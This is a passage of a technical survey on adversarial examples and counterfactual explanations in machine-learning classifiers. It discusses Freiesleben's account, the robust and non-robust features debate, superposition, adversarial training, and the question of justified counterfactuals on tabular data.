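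Freiesleben also suggests treating adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that still affect the prediction. A causal model of the data could then identify them without asking people for labels. He admits that such models are very hard to obtain and may not suit pixels. They might work better if they described objects and how the pixels depend on them.

Existing on-manifold searches only partly answer his question. Stutz and colleagues kept each search within the original class to make sure the true label didn't change. Their search therefore couldn't return a correctly labelled image of another class, even if one was closer. Shamir and colleagues didn't impose this restriction and still found flips too small to see, though their autoencoders may have allowed changes that real photographs never show.

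To test this directly, researchers could run the same search on the same classifiers using several distance measures, allow it to move from one class to another, and have people label the results. The outcome would also depend on the classifier, because changing the distance measure would not move the confident regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured. A search on the manifold should return fewer errors as ordinary accuracy improves, because Stutz and colleagues found that additional training data helped there.

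## Are the labels in these regions arbitrary, or do they follow real patterns in the data?

Freiesleben claims that a classifier's labels aren't trustworthy in unseen regions, which could mean that they are little better than random guesses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these labels often follow real patterns. They claim that photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see but that predict what the photograph shows. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and a search can then flip the label by changing them. Freiesleben calls this a "radically different view".

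### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training distribution. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still does so after the most damaging change δ from a permitted set:

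E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label of ordinary images, but small changes can make it point to the wrong label.

For a linear feature, f(x) = w·x plus a constant, an L2 change of length ε can lower y · f(x) by up to ε‖w‖. Scaling the feature to variance 1 makes ‖w‖ equal to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the images in the direction of w. If the feature's correlation with the label, measured as the average of y · f(x), is ρ before the change, the worst-case correlation is therefore ρ − ε/σ. When ρ and ε are both 0.5, a feature with σ = 5 keeps a correlation of 0.4, while one with σ = 0.1 drops to −4.5. Non-robust linear features are thus useful features in low-variance directions, and tilting the boundary towards the data in such a direction can make the classifier more accurate.

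Ilyas and colleagues also proved a result for two normally distributed classes with the same covariance. If an attacker pays a price C for the size of a change, the attack increases the loss by

Σ [ (Cv_i / (Cv_i − 1))² − 1 ]

where the v_i are the variances in each direction. With C = 20 and a total variance of 2, the increase is 0.22 if two directions share the variance equally, and 3.05 if they have 1.9 and 0.1. The loss here measures how badly the changed image fits its class, not whether its label flips. But the result is consistent with the two-pixel example, where the variances were also very uneven.

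### Training on the wrong labels

The main experiment began with an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and searched for a change that would make the network assign the image to that class. The change had an L2 length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 grey levels per pixel value. They then relabelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on the altered images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

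In one version, they chose the target classes at random. In another, they shifted every label to the next class on the list, so all the cats became "deer" and all the dogs became "frog". These are the accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
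| Altered images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The results for Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge because it groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine, and 118 of the 203 are dogs. Unless the test set was balanced, a classifier that labelled every image "dog" would be right about 58 per cent of the time.

The most surprising result is the one for shifted labels on CIFAR-10. The new network gave 43.7 per cent of test images their correct labels and only 16.2 per cent the shifted ones, whereas a network that had learned from the visible content would have called a test cat "deer" and got almost everything wrong. When an adversarially trained network produced the changes instead, the figures were 5.8 and 65.5 per cent, so the new network had mostly learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels.

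This suggests that the changes contain information about the target class. To recognise real deer, the new network must have learned something from the altered cat photographs that is also present in real photographs of deer. If the search had instead exploited a quirk of the first network, such as a large leftover weight on a corner pixel that is black in every photograph, the new network would have learned that a bright corner means "deer", which would not help it classify ordinary photographs.

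### Could the new network have learned in some other way?

Gabriel Goh pointed out that a search can also leak a little visible information into the training set. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a single robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and changes of at most 0.1. Random relabelling removes the link between the feature and the label, but the search adds 0.1 to images with the target "cat" and subtracts 0.1 from images with the target "dog", which is enough for a new network to learn the right rule. This leak can't explain the result for shifted labels. If every cat is relabelled "dog", the search only lowers the feature from 1 to 0.9, so a network trained on that feature would still learn the wrong rule.

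Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that it couldn't have copied the weights, because the experiment also works with networks of different designs. They accepted that it may have copied the features, but argued that a network that copied features that don't generalise wouldn't generalise either. This seems right, though it also means the information came from the first network's training on correctly labelled photographs.

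Ilyas and colleagues found that images that look nothing like their labels can still contain real patterns from the data. They started from random noise and altered it until an ordinary network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to a particular training photograph. They then gave each altered image its photograph's label and trained a new network on them, which classified 45.6 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The noise images that Salvatore and colleagues sampled from confident regions may therefore contain real patterns too, although they made theirs differently, by raising a class probability.

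The same procedure, using an adversarially trained network and starting from randomly chosen photographs, produced a training set with mostly robust features. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4 per cent accuracy on normal test images and 48.2 per cent robust accuracy against L2 changes of 0.25. On the original photographs, ordinary training gave 4.5 per cent robust accuracy against changes of that size, and adversarial training gave 82.5 per cent. Changing only the training images therefore made a network considerably more robust.

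### Errors that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that there are also errors without useful information. He trained one network, f, to attack, and ten more of the same design from different random starts. For an image with the correct label y and a target t, his search minimises

loss_f(x′, t) + average of loss_i(x′, y) over the ten other networks

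The changed image x′ therefore has to fool f while the other ten still label it correctly. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels on CIFAR-10. In this table, the last two columns give the results on ordinary test images for networks trained on the altered ones:

| Limit and search | Fools f | Also fools a newly trained network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
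| L-infinity 8/255, ordinary search | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity 8/255, Nakkiran's search | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2 2.5, ordinary search | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2 2.5, Nakkiran's search | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's changes fooled f almost every time, but a network trained on the changed images learned only to match their visible content with the shifted labels. The ordinary search also produced weaker results than in the original experiment, and under L-infinity the new network gave more shifted labels than correct ones.

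Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also think the results strengthen the link between useful features and transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered images with shifted labels. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original adversarial images. Nakkiran's changes fit the same trend, since they hardly transfer and networks learn almost nothing from them.

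*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls errors of this kind "adversarial bugs", meaning errors specific to one set of weights. Nakkiran concludes that they are abundant, but his search deliberately avoids changes that fool other networks, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary search for the smallest change finds a bug.

Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. Take any robust feature f and define f′ as f plus 1,000 times the brightness of a corner pixel that is always black in the data. The two agree on every real image, so f′ is as useful as f, but brightening the corner slightly can reverse it. The definition therefore counts f′ as non-robust, even though the corner contains no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such combinations, but point out that these combinations couldn't have produced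 the experimental results. The relabelling experiment is therefore better than the definition at separating real patterns from arbitrary ones.

### Vulnerability without non-robust patterns

In another example, Nakkiran used images that were all black (−1) or all white (+1), with pixel noise of up to 0.1. A simple linear classifier can still label these images correctly after L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images, 10 per cent of them mislabelled, until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip the network's prediction on almost every test image.

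The network was still robust after one pass through the data. Nakkiran suggests that to fit the wrong labels later, its scores had to change very steeply as the image changed. The data contain no hidden pattern for the network to learn, so the vulnerability comes from overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues note that networks trained on these images don't become vulnerable without the wrong labels or overfitting, and they take this as further evidence that the dataset matters.

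### Are the patterns useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, following the feature-matching method of Ilyas and colleagues, and trained networks on these images in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and diffusion models remove noise. To test what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy for a network trained the same way on the original images.

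On Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training reached 88 per cent of the usual accuracy with robust features and 65 per cent with non-robust ones. Diffusion models reached 86 and 14 per cent respectively. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning reached 79 per cent with robust features and 43 per cent with non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts". They also found that the robust training images gave only limited robustness against stronger attacks.

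These results count against treating the patterns as general knowledge about objects. They are weaker evidence that the patterns don't predict the class, because training without labels does little to make a model learn a faint pattern, even one that predicts the labels well. Results from training with labels matter more for deciding whether a classifier's label is arbitrary.

### More features than dimensions

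Other researchers look for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with n values can represent more than n features if each feature has its own direction and some of the directions overlap. This is called superposition. If the activations add up to h = Σ a_i v_i, where a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction, with length 1, then reading off feature j gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

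The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small when few features are active at once, as in most ordinary images, but a search can find combinations of features that make it large.

For example, suppose a network must pick which of four classes has the most evidence, but the evidence, x₁ to x₄, passes through a layer with only two values, x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄. These values are the scores for classes 1 and 2, and their negatives are the scores for classes 3 and 4. Apart from ties, the network is always right when at most two classes have any evidence. It is also right about the input (0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1), where class 1 scores 0.7 and the runner-up, class 2, scores 0.4.

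The smallest L2 change that produces a tie is (−0.075, 0.075, 0.075, −0.075), with a length of 0.15. Class 1 still has the most evidence at that point, so the network is wrong as soon as it switches to class 2. The evidence for class 2 matches the evidence for class 1 only after a change of at least 0.21. If the layer had four values, the network could store each class separately, and the smallest change that flips the label would produce a correctly labelled member of class 2.

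In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a larger version of this task. They could calculate the true class after any change, so they could check every error without asking people. The changes their searches found closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each change size produced no errors, because every change that flipped the network's label also changed the true class.

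They also varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together. When it appeared independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5 per cent of errors transferred between them. When the evidence followed a strong common pattern, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98 per cent transferred.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and adversarial vulnerability affect each other, using toy networks that had to reconstruct 100 features from 20 values. Making the features rarer increased superposition, meaning the networks stored more features in the same 20 values, and generally made them more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition. However, errors in these networks are inaccurate reconstructions rather than wrong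 labels.

### Does superposition explain errors on photographs?

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a ResNet18, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network more robust. Instead, they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders worked better on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

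Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They used the overlaps between the class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer, but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one.

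The high correlation is partly built into the method. To a first approximation, an attack changes the score of each class by w_c · Δh, where w_c is the direction for that class and Δh is the shift in the narrow layer. In two dimensions, a shift towards the target class leaves little room for any other change. The network with two dimensions was also only 58.7 per cent accurate, compared with 89.3 per cent for the one with ten. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger regularisation squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The overlaps between classes therefore predicted little about the attack when regularisation was weakest. Superposition in earlier layers could still matter.

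Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples. Superposition also blurs the distinction between arbitrary labels and real patterns. In the four-class example, part of the smallest change helps flip the label to class 2 by adding evidence for class 3. The network learned about class 3 from real data, but this evidence doesn't support the class 2 label.

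### An unseen image can still follow a learned pattern

Suppose an image has three measurements. People judge by the first, x, which averages −1 for cats and +1 for deer, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The second, y, is a faint pattern that averages −0.01 for cats and +0.01 for deer, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The third, z, is always 0. If x and y are independent and normally distributed within each class, the most accurate classifier uses the score 32x + 5,000y, with a positive score meaning "deer". A trained network might also have a 5,000z term left over from its random starting weights, which wouldn't affect its accuracy.

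A typical cat has a score of −82. Raising y by 0.02 changes the score to +18 and the label to "deer". The new image is in an unseen region, because its y is 10 standard deviations from the average for cats and its x is 8 standard deviations from the average for deer. People would still call it a cat, so the label is an error. But the label isn't arbitrary, because the network learned from real photographs that this value of y means "deer".

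Raising z by 0.02 has the same effect on the score and again produces an unseen image with the wrong label, but this time nothing in the data supports the label. If the leftover weight had been −5,000, the same change would have made the network more confident that the image was a cat.

Freiesleben is therefore right in both cases that the image is unseen and misclassified. His account conflicts with that of Ilyas and colleagues only if "not trustworthy" means that the label is arbitrary, which is true for z but not for y. He also grants that networks haven't learned the robust concepts people use, which fits a network that relies on y. Stevinson and colleagues likewise expect changes that exploit interference to be off the data manifold, because ordinary images don't activate the same combinations of features.

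Each account may explain only part of the smallest change. In this example, the smallest change raises y and z by about 0.0082 each and barely changes x. Its length is 0.0116, compared with 0.0164 for a change in y or z alone.

### Which observations would separate the accounts?

More ordinary photographs wouldn't distinguish y from z, because they would confirm that y is useful and still contain no variation in z. Both are therefore compatible with the finding by Stutz and colleagues that more training data barely reduced the success of pixel searches.

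Training the same network again from other random starts would be more informative. The weight on y should stay about the same, while the weight on z should change. Researchers could then measure how much of each smallest change the networks have in common. Counting how often the errors transfer is less reliable, because a change that barely crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's, even if both respond to the same pattern. In the 2013 experiments, larger changes transferred much more often.

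The relabelling experiment could be repeated with the smallest changes that flip the label. Ilyas and colleagues instead changed each image to make the network favour the target class as strongly as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change, which may add more of the useful pattern than a minimal change needs. If a network trained on minimally changed images did better than chance on ordinary photographs, even with shifted labels, the minimal changes would have to contain real patterns too. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the patterns might be present but too faint to learn.

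Researchers could measure the smallest change that makes a network mislabel each image, with and without Nakkiran's requirement that other networks still label the changed image correctly. If the requirement made this change much larger, the nearest errors would mostly depend on patterns that the networks share. If it made little difference, quirks of a single network would be enough to explain how close the errors are.

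## When does the same search return a correctly labelled input?

Let b again be the distance from a correctly labelled input to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently, and t the distance to the nearest one that competent judges would label differently. The search can return a genuine member of another class only if b is at least t. In ordinary image networks, b is far smaller than t for nearly every image. In some problems, t is small to begin with. More data or different training might also increase b, and a modified search might skip the nearest flips. Freiesleben attributes the errors largely to how little of the input space the training data cover, so on his account these changes should help if they improve coverage or keep the search in well-covered regions.

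### More training images

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) compares how much data accuracy and robustness require in a simple model with two classes. An image with d pixel values and the label y, which is +1 or −1, follows the distribution

x ∼ N(yθ*, σ²I)

The mean images of the two classes are θ* and −θ*, and every pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. At the paper's chosen noise level, a single labelled image is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that also resists L-infinity changes takes significantly more images. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) explain that the number needed grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the number of pixels.

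To see why, suppose there are 10,000 pixels, every value in θ* is 1, and σ is 5. A simple learner multiplies each of its n training images by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight should be 1 but has an error with a standard deviation of 5/√n. On a new image, these errors mostly cancel out, but a search can make them add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out for linear classifiers. Since all the pixels are equally informative, the ideal rule goes by the total brightness of the image. The approximate results are:

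| Training images | Error on new images | Error after the worst change of 0.5 per pixel | Smallest change per pixel that flips a typical image | Progress of that flip towards the ideal boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | nearly 100% | 0.25 | 4% |
| 4 | practically 0 | 71% | 0.46 | 14% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.4% | 0.66 | 31% |
| 25 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.86 | 59% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.99 | 95% |

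With one training image, the classifier mislabels only about 4 new images in 100,000, but a change of 0.25 per pixel, a twentieth of the noise, is enough to flip a typical image. That change moves the image's total brightness only 4 per cent of the way to the ideal boundary, so the new label is wrong. With 100 training images, the smallest change that flips an image takes it almost to the ideal boundary, and a slightly larger change would produce a correctly labelled member of the other class. If the images had 16 times as many pixels and twice the noise, one training image would still be enough for accuracy, but the same robustness would take four times as many training images as before.

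Freiesleben's argument predicts that more data will help, but doesn't explain why it helps here. A hundred points leave a 10,000-dimensional space almost as empty as one point does. The extra images make the weights more precise, which moves the boundary to the right place everywhere, including regions with no data.

Deep networks don't seem to benefit in the same way from training on more ordinary images alone. When Stutz and colleagues enlarged the training set, test error fell, but pixel searches succeeded about as often as before, except on adversarially trained networks.

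### Adversarial training on generated images

Adversarial training looks for network weights w that keep the loss low even after the most damaging permitted change δ to each training image x_i with label y_i:

min_w Σ_i max_δ loss(f_w(x_i + δ), y_i)

Adversarial training takes a lot of data, so researchers have turned to generated images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a more recent diffusion model than earlier work, without adding photographs from outside the standard datasets. On CIFAR-10, they reached a robust accuracy of 70.69 per cent for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, 4.58 points above the previous best on the RobustBench leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by 8.03 points to 42.67 per cent.

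These gains fit the coverage argument fairly well. A good generator produces realistic images that are missing from the training set, and Freiesleben considers such inputs the most dangerous. But the networks also trained on adversarially altered images, which can't have helped by covering the space of possible changes. The permitted changes to one CIFAR-10 image form a cube with 3,072 dimensions and about 10^925 corners, and training can include only a tiny fraction of them. The choice of corners matters much more than their number. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on randomly chosen corners of a similar cube, it stayed almost as easy to fool.

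*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated how far this approach could go by fitting formulas that predict robust accuracy from training resources and the quality of the generated images. The formulas imply that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. If that is roughly right, a lack of images can't be the only obstacle.

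The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. In a small study, people scored about 90 per cent on the altered images too, because roughly 10 per cent of those images no longer fitted their original labels. Robust accuracy counts any label other than the original as a mistake, even if it fits the altered image better.

So for some images, a change of 8/255 per value is enough to reach t. If the same share applied to Wang and colleagues' best network, about 10 of its 29 percentage points of remaining error would come from such images. Some of them may be genuine members of another class, while others may be ambiguous, no longer fitting the old label but not clearly fitting the new one either.

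*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used diffusion models in another way, training classifiers to align their internal representations with those of a diffusion model. This consistently improved adversarial training across several settings and datasets, beyond what generated images can do alone. Coverage doesn't predict this improvement, because the diffusion model supplies a way of representing images as well as more images. The classifiers' representations also became easier to disentangle, which is compatible with the theory that overlapping features cause some of the errors.

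### Do the changes begin to look like the new class?

Adversarial training increases the smallest change needed to flip a network's label, from about 1.3 to 5 units for MNIST digits. Images sampled from the regions where one robust network was confident also looked like horses and dogs, though those searches started from noise rather than real images. If the smallest changes to real images also make them resemble the new class, the new label is more likely to be right.

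*Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, a bachelor's thesis by Appachi Senthilkumar (2024), measured this for small networks with one hidden layer. One network was trained normally on MNIST, and three were trained adversarially with changes of up to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3 per pixel. For each network, Appachi Senthilkumar generated counterfactuals in five runs, each with a different set of 100 test digits, and measured how much each counterfactual differed from the 100 most similar real images of the target class, using an index that compares image structure. A lower score means a more plausible image.

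One version of the search stopped as soon as the network gave the target class a probability above 0.5. The other continued until the slope of the loss was nearly zero or it had taken 1,000 steps.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy after changes of up to 0.2 | Implausibility just past the boundary | Implausibility further in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
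| Adversarial, up to 0.05 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| Adversarial, up to 0.1 | 98.4% | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| Adversarial, up to 0.3 | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |

When the search continued past the boundary, the strongest adversarial training reduced implausibility by 43 per cent. In the thesis's example, the search turned a 3 into a far more convincing 8 than it did with the ordinary network. Even the weakest adversarial training achieved about three-quarters of this improvement, although its network still misclassified nearly all the attacked digits. Earlier work by Augustin, Meinke and Hein, cited in the thesis, found that counterfactuals from robust image classifiers showed clearer features of the target class.

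The improvement was only about 6 per cent for inputs just past the boundary, which are closer to what a minimal-perturbation search returns. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the smallest flips become correct. A large improvement so close to the boundary may not be possible, because the smallest change that flips even a perfect classifier may produce an ambiguous image.

The thesis's search also differed from the usual one by giving a weight of 0.01 to staying close to the original and 0.5 to a term that favours inputs typical of the target class by the network's own measure. The recognisable digits therefore show what the robust networks had learned about each class, but they aren't the closest inputs that change the network's label. And the score measures resemblance to real digits, which isn't quite the same as asking people for the correct label.

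All four networks learned from the same digits, so their differences can't come from how well those digits cover the input space. The coverage argument therefore doesn't predict these differences unless the altered copies also count as coverage.

### Steering the search towards real examples

An ordinary classifier can also produce recognisable counterfactuals if the search changes. Freiesleben describes several methods for images. Van Looveren and Klaise use class prototypes to make the results realistic. In one example, their method turns a 6 into a 5, and the change shows how much the classifier relies on the line at the lower left. Poyiadzi and colleagues restrict the path the search can take, and Goyal and colleagues compare an image with one from another class to find the regions that shift the label.

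Another common approach for tables takes into account the distance from the result to the closest training example. A simple version shows why this works. Suppose the search minimises

d(x, x′) + β d(x′, z)

where x′ must receive the target label, z is the nearest training example that really has it and that the classifier labels correctly, and β sets the price of straying from z. If z is 10 units from x and there is an error 0.1 units from x, then the error is at least 9.9 units from z. With β = 0.5, the error costs at least 5.05, and z costs 10. The error may therefore still win. With β = 2, the error costs at least 19.9, so z wins easily. In fact, the triangle inequality guarantees that z is the cheapest result whenever β is above 1.

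Both searches use the same classifier, which still makes the error 0.1 units away, but the modified search skips it. A realistic counterfactual image is therefore no evidence that the classifier is right about every input closer to the original. The result does support Freiesleben's view that results are more reliable near the training data, though in this extreme case the search only returns a training example whose label was already known.

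A more distant counterfactual can be a misleading explanation. Freiesleben argues that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to show which changes were necessary. Suppose a rejected loan applicant could be shown either the closest counterfactual or a slightly more distant one that makes the same changes but also switches her gender from female to male. If she is shown the second, gender will seem to have affected the decision even though changing it made no difference.

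### Why tables may be different

Freiesleben expected better results on tabular data because classifiers extrapolate better there, sparse changes keep the simpler dependencies between variables intact, and extra constraints hold the result near the data. The third reason concerns the search and gives little evidence about whether the classifier makes nearby errors. Whether the first two hold depends on the table and classifier.

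His premise that images of different classes lie far apart suggests a further reason. In many tables, the classes meet or overlap, so t can be very small. Suppose the right decision is to approve anyone who earns at least £29,000, and an applicant earns £28,500. If the classifier's boundary is £300 too high, the search returns £29,300, and the approval is correct. If it is £300 too low, the search returns £28,700, and the approval is an error. When both mistakes are equally common, half the results are correct, even though the classifier never places the threshold exactly right. A photograph of a cat is usually so far from any photograph of a dog that a slightly misplaced boundary wouldn't help the search reach one.

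In the thesis, Appachi Senthilkumar also trained networks on a table of Californian housing data with eight variables, and the results are consistent with a smaller t. The strongest adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7 to 77.1 per cent, a much bigger loss than on MNIST. It made results just past the boundary more plausible, reducing their average distance from real examples from 1.67 to 1.20, but further past the boundary the distance rose from 2.36 to 2.76. Appachi Senthilkumar points out that a small change to a row can completely change its meaning. Adversarial training keeps the original label after every change, so on such data it may teach the network wrong answers.

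The correct label is also harder to define. For a loan, it might be whether the person would repay, but nobody can observe that for an imaginary applicant with a higher salary. Advice such as "earn £1,000 more" can be easy to understand and follow even if nobody knows whether the resulting approval would be correct.

### Attacks and explanations on the same tables

If tables give better results because of the data, an attack designed for images should behave much like an explanation method when both run on the same table. Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out when this happens. They wrote Wachter's objective as

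(f(x′) − s)² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

Here s is the target score, and λ multiplies the distance, whereas in the earlier version it multiplied the label term. If the score is linear near x with slope w, the best change is

(s − f(x)) w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

DeepFool's step is −f(x)w/‖w‖². The two agree when the target is the boundary, s = 0, and λ approaches zero. In the earlier two-pixel example, with w = (3, 4) and a score of 3, DeepFool changes the pixels by (−0.36, −0.48). Wachter's search with λ = 1 changes them by about (−0.346, −0.462) and stops just short of the boundary. (The paper gives a positive value of λ for exact agreement, ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), which seems to be a slip. In this example it would make the step 4 per cent too short.)

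The paper also compares two methods that search over the inputs of a generative model instead of changing the variables directly. One finds "natural" adversarial examples and the other finds realistic counterfactuals. If they use the same generator and hold no variables fixed, their objectives are identical.

They tested both pairs on tables about income, bail and credit. For neural networks, they ranked the variables by how much each method changed them, then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same ranking. Wachter's method and DeepFool had an average correlation of 0.97 on the bail data and 0.93 on the income data. For the two generator methods, the figures were 1.00 and 0.98. Correlations between methods from different pairs were lower, between 0.63 and 0.74.

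Calling a search an attack or an explanation therefore makes little difference to what it returns. These experiments used L2 distance and let the search change any variable, so they left out the sparse distances and most of the constraints in Freiesleben's account. The comparison didn't establish how many results had the wrong label. If experts labelled them, the error rate would show whether searches on tabular data still produce fewer errors without sparse distances and those constraints.

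### Counterfactuals with no path to the data

Some evidence suggests that classifiers for tabular data extrapolate less well than Freiesleben expects. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual "justified" if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example with the same label without crossing a decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a region that the classifier gives that label but that contains no correctly classified training example.

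The test starts from an input x and finds the nearest training example that the classifier correctly assigns to another class. It then samples points uniformly from a ball around x that just reaches this example. Sampled points that the classifier gives the example's label form a chain if each is within a small distance ε of the next. Any chain that includes the training example is justified. For the other chains, the test samples successive layers farther from x until they connect to a different training example or stop growing. Chains that stop growing before they reach one are unjustified.

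They applied the test to four datasets, using random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For one dataset, they also used a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Then they checked three explanation methods on the most vulnerable inputs, those for which more than a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified:

| Data and classifier | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share unjustified | Justified results: smallest L2 change | Justified results: highest confidence within a limit | Justified results: fewest variables changed |
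|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | – | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84% | 86% | 100% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| Criminal reoffending, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

(The published average for iris, 0.05 per cent, is too low to be consistent with having any inputs above a quarter, so the table omits it.)

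Between 29 and 81 per cent of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. This supports the premise that classifiers can assign unsupported labels in unseen regions. It also shows that the premise applies to tabular data, which counts against a general claim that tabular classifiers extrapolate well. Random forests produce the kind of isolated pocket that Szegedy and colleagues suspected in image networks. In one artificial example, a forest of three trees was 98 per cent accurate but assigned a small square to the wrong class, with no training example of that class inside it.

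The explanation methods avoided these regions more often than not. The search for the smallest L2 change did worst or tied for worst on every dataset, and the search that changed the fewest variables did best or tied for best. Freiesleben would expect this from sparse changes. Laugel and colleagues suggest that a method can favour connected regions if it allows a somewhat larger change.

But a justified counterfactual can still be an error. All of a linear classifier's counterfactuals are justified, because each label's region is a single convex piece, yet its boundary can tilt until it almost touches the data. Fawzi and colleagues found paths from mislabelled photographs to real members of the assigned class that stay within that class's region, so those errors would also count as justified. Laugel and colleagues report similar findings from their early experiments on adversarial examples.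 The test therefore can't separate correct labels from wrong ones. It measures how often a classifier assigns a label to inputs that no path within that label's region connects to a real example, and by that measure some tabular classifiers do worse than image networks.

The percentages also depend on the size of the ball. An input far from other classes gets a larger ball, which has more room for unsupported regions, many of which may be much further from the input than the closest flip. The method also requires dense sampling of the ball, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Laugel and colleagues left high-dimensional data for later work.

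### Are easy counterfactuals a sign of overfitting?

Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues argue in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) that a classifier has probably overfitted more if its counterfactuals are easier to find. An overfitted boundary bends around individual training examples, so on average it runs closer to them. They measure how easy counterfactuals are to find by the probability that a random change of length at most ε flips the label, leaving out changes too short to reach the boundary.

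For a flat boundary at distance γ in n dimensions, with the changes spread evenly, the probability is

½ · εⁿ/(εⁿ − γⁿ) · I(1 − (γ/ε)²; (n + 1)/2, ½)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, and ½ · I is the share of the ball of radius ε that lies beyond the boundary. The probability approaches one half as the boundary approaches the example, and zero as γ approaches ε.

They trained classifiers on tables of data about drinking water and air quality, and estimated the probability from 1,000 random changes to each training example. The probability rose with training accuracy, but it rose less in networks trained with dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off some units during training.

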